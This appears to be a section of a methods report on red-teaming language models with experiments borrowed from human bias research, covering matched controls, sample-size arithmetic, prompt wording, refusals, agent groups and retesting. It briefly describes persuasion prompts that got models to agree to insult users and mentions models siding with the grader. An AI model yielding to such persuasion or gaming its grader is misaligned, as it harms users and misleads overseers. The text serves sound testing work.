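Only framing met Kraishan's standard for a reliable reversal, and the order of subtraction may explain that result. Other findings support the argument better. People tend to agree with survey statements, while the models Braun tested tended to disagree. And no tester could have predicted from a list of human biases that leading models miscount objects in pictures.

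The two positions can be reconciled. A checklist misleads testers if they assume that every item will run in the human direction, or that a model with no faults on the list has no faults. But it is still a useful source of questions. Kraishan found the negative scores by testing six biases from the human catalogue.

### Controls and directions

Before running anything, testers should write down what they will change in the prompt, which way they expect the answers to move and how large a change would matter. Otherwise they can find a psychological label for almost any result afterwards.

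The next step is a matched control, which keeps testers from crediting an appeal with an effect that something else in the message caused. In the preliminary persuasion study, for example, a message saying that most other models had agreed to insult the user seemed to sway GPT-4o mini, but the matched control, which said that few had agreed, worked almost as well.

Even with a well-matched control, a red team may not be able to tell whether a shift in a model's answers is an error. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When users asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models said "yes" 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. People also tend to favour existing arrangements, which psychologists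 call status quo bias. But the models' preference may be partly reasonable, because an existing plan may have survived earlier scrutiny and changing course can be expensive. To isolate the bias, a control would have to state that the evidence and the costs of switching are the same in both cases. Testing several subjects also helps, because the preference was clearest in questions about policy and a red team that asked only about recipes could have underestimated it.

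Testers should also look for shifts in both directions, or they may record a reversal as no effect. Kraishan recommends auditing each bias and each direction separately. An average can also hide shifts. If a change of wording raises compliance by 20 points on three requests and lowers it by 20 on three others, the average change is zero, although the wording affected all six. Averaging the sizes of the shifts without their signs gives 20 points, but random variation makes this average positive even when the wording has no effect. Testers can allow for this by running the control twice and measuring how far the two sets of results differ.

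### How many wordings?

A single prompt is a poor test of a general principle because its exact wording may matter more than the principle. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Pagliaro, 2026, *Electronics*) tested 11 biases in eight models with pairs of control and treatment prompts, and separated the uncertainty caused by random variation between replies from the uncertainty caused by the prompt's formulation. Formulation was the larger source for most of the biases. Many effects were statistically significant in an analysis of individual trials but failed a more conservative test that compared versions of the prompt.

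Random variation still matters. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias in language models, reports an instability of 10.5% across three matched wordings and 6.3% across identical calls. More than half of the instability across wordings might therefore have appeared even if the wording had not changed. In 9 of the 28 pairs of models compared, the model that was less biased on one task was more biased on another.

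A sample-size calculation shows what this means in practice. Suppose that a model complies with 35% of control prompts, and a red team wants to be able to detect a rise to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (statisticians call this 80% power). If all conversations are independent, the number needed in each arm, meaning the control or the treatment, is

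n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.35 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.45 − 0.35)² ≈ 373

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two arms.

Replies to the same wording usually resemble one another, however, so they aren't independent. The correlation ρ expresses this resemblance, from 0 if knowing the wording tells us nothing about the reply to 1 if every reply to a wording is the same. With m conversations per wording, the team has to multiply the sample by

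design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 conversations per wording and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the team needs about 4,070 conversations in each arm, or about 41 wordings. The table shows how these numbers change if the team runs each wording more or less often.

| Conversations per wording | Design effect | Conversations per arm | Wordings per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 373 | 373 |
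| 10 | 1.9 | about 710 | 71 |
| 100 | 10.9 | about 4,070 | 41 |
| 500 | 50.9 | about 19,000 | 38 |

Going from 100 to 500 conversations per wording requires almost 15,000 more conversations in total and reduces the number of wordings needed by three. At this correlation, repeating one wording can never provide more information than ten independent conversations, because the limit is 1 ÷ ρ. A team with a fixed budget should therefore add wordings before it adds repetitions.

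A correlation of 0.1 is realistic. In the main study by Meincke and colleagues, compliance with the seven control prompts averaged 36% and ranged from 19% to 57%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The correlation is the variance between wordings divided by the total variance, which gives 0.15² ÷ (0.36 × 0.64), or about 0.1. Those prompts differed in their settings as well as their wording, so compliance might vary less among close paraphrases. A team could run a small pilot to get its own estimate.

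Matched controls can considerably reduce the number of wordings needed. The calculation above treats the wordings in the two arms as unrelated. If every treatment prompt has its own control, whatever makes a wording effective in general affects both prompts and largely cancels out, leaving the variation in the effect itself. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between wordings, about 14 pairs with 100 conversations per prompt are enough to detect the same rise. This assumption is also plausible, since the seven lifts in the persuasion study had a standard deviation of about 11 points.

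The same reasoning applies to test problems. Kraishan made thousands of calls but used only five problems per bias, so several effects were statistically unreliable.

### Familiar experiments and missing answers

A red team that borrows a famous experiment should leave out its name and use new content. Omitting the name keeps testers from mistaking a reaction to it for a general weakness. That could have happened with gpt-oss-120B, which followed a wrong majority only when the prompt named the experiment. New content also helps testers avoid missing a real weakness, because a model can ignore an anchor on questions it can answer and follow it on questions it can't.

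Testers also need a human comparison for the new version if they want to claim that the model behaves like people. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, now titled *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder and colleagues stress that the loss of similarity after small edits varied between models. They advise researchers to check how well models match people in their specific experiment. A red team that only wants to find failures can skip this step, since a harmful answer is harmful whether or not people would have given it.

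Red-team results should include refusals. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues found that models often refused to answer ambiguous questions about social groups instead of giving an unbiased answer. These ambiguous questions made up about half of the social questions. If testers discard refusals, models' answers can seem to have changed when the only difference is which models answered.

Suppose that a model gets 100 prompts in each of two conditions (the figures are invented):

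| | Refusals | Answers | Biased answers | Biased share of answers | Biased share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10 | 90 | 27 | 30% | 27% |
| Treatment | 40 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 24% |

The treatment produced fewer biased answers, and its clearest effect was to quadruple refusals. Yet bias seems to rise from 30% to 40% when only the answers are counted. Reporting both percentages and the refusals keeps testers from drawing the wrong conclusion. Testers should also report replies that their software can't read. In Kraishan's study, one Qwen3 model gave a raw number instead of choosing an option in 7.2% of its replies, mostly on anchoring problems. Kraishan excluded those replies and reported the exclusion, so readers can judge whether it matters.

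### Groups of agents

Tests of single models can miss failures that arise when models interact. Kraishan cites work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli on biases that emerge in populations of agents. Whether a group corrects its members' errors, as developers may expect, depends on how similar those errors are. If three agents each make a mistake 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the agents are copies of one model that fail on the same questions, the vote is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single agent.

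A red team should therefore give the same task to agents alone and in groups, and vary how many other agents make the error, whether any agent objects and whether the agents are copies. Comparing these conditions would help distinguish conformity from a failure that every copy would have made alone. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack could not make this distinction. Each group run counts as one independent observation because its agents influence one another, so ten runs with 100 agents each provide ten observations of group behaviour.

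### Retesting

Results from one model are weak evidence about its successor, so a developer can't assume that a new model has kept or lost the old one's human-like failures. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave several families of models experiments originally designed to show human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

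Persuasion had a weaker effect on the newer models that Meincke and colleagues tested, but Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be surprising if the problem ever disappeared. Kraishan warns that providers can update a model without changing its name, so testers should retest existing models as well as new ones and record the date of every run. They should also record how much the model reasoned, because some models ignore the reasoning limit that a tester sets.

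It makes sense to reuse part of the test from one model to the next and write the rest anew. The reused prompts allow a direct comparison, and the new ones show whether an improvement extends beyond prompts that the developer may have used or that may have appeared in the model's training data.

### Dividing the effort

Tests based on human psychology are most useful for failures that involve pressure from a user or a group, and for judgements that have no checkable answer. Automated search can cover far more wordings than people could write, including some that no theory would suggest. Reasoning about how a model was trained is the best source of tests for failures without a close human counterpart, such as siding with the grader or answering the familiar version of a question that has been altered.

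Human hypotheses and automated variation also work well together. For *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), Knipper, Knipper and colleagues compiled 220 decision scenarios covering eight human biases, then used software to vary the prompts in controlled ways and collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. According to Kraishan, the responses were consistent with the biases in 18% to 57% of cases. Someone still has to check a sample of the variations, because a program that rewrites a scenario can easily change its meaning and invalidate the comparison with its matched control.

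Automated search also favors wordings that succeed by luck. Suppose a program tries 1,000 wordings ten times each, and the model's true compliance rate is 35% for every wording. About five wordings will still produce compliance in at least eight of their ten conversations by chance. Testers therefore have to rerun the apparent winners in new conversations before reporting a rate. Even then, the rate applies to prompts that the program selected for causing failures, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter the problem.

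None of the studies discussed here compares how many failures the three approaches find for the same effort, so any fixed division would be a guess. A reasonable start is to give each approach an equal share of a first round, then move effort towards whichever finds the most serious failures that the others missed. The overlap between two approaches is informative as well. Suppose that human-inspired tests find 20 failures, automated search finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap:

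estimated total = 20 × 30 ÷ 12 = 50

Together, the two approaches have found 38 different failures, so about 12 probably remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the approaches work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. If both tend to find the same obvious failures, more than that remain.

The division should also depend on the product. For an assistant that talks to the public, much of the risk comes from users who persuade, insist or mislead, and psychologists have studied all three. For agents that write code with little supervision, a red team has more reason to start with what the agents' training rewarded and how the agents behave in groups.
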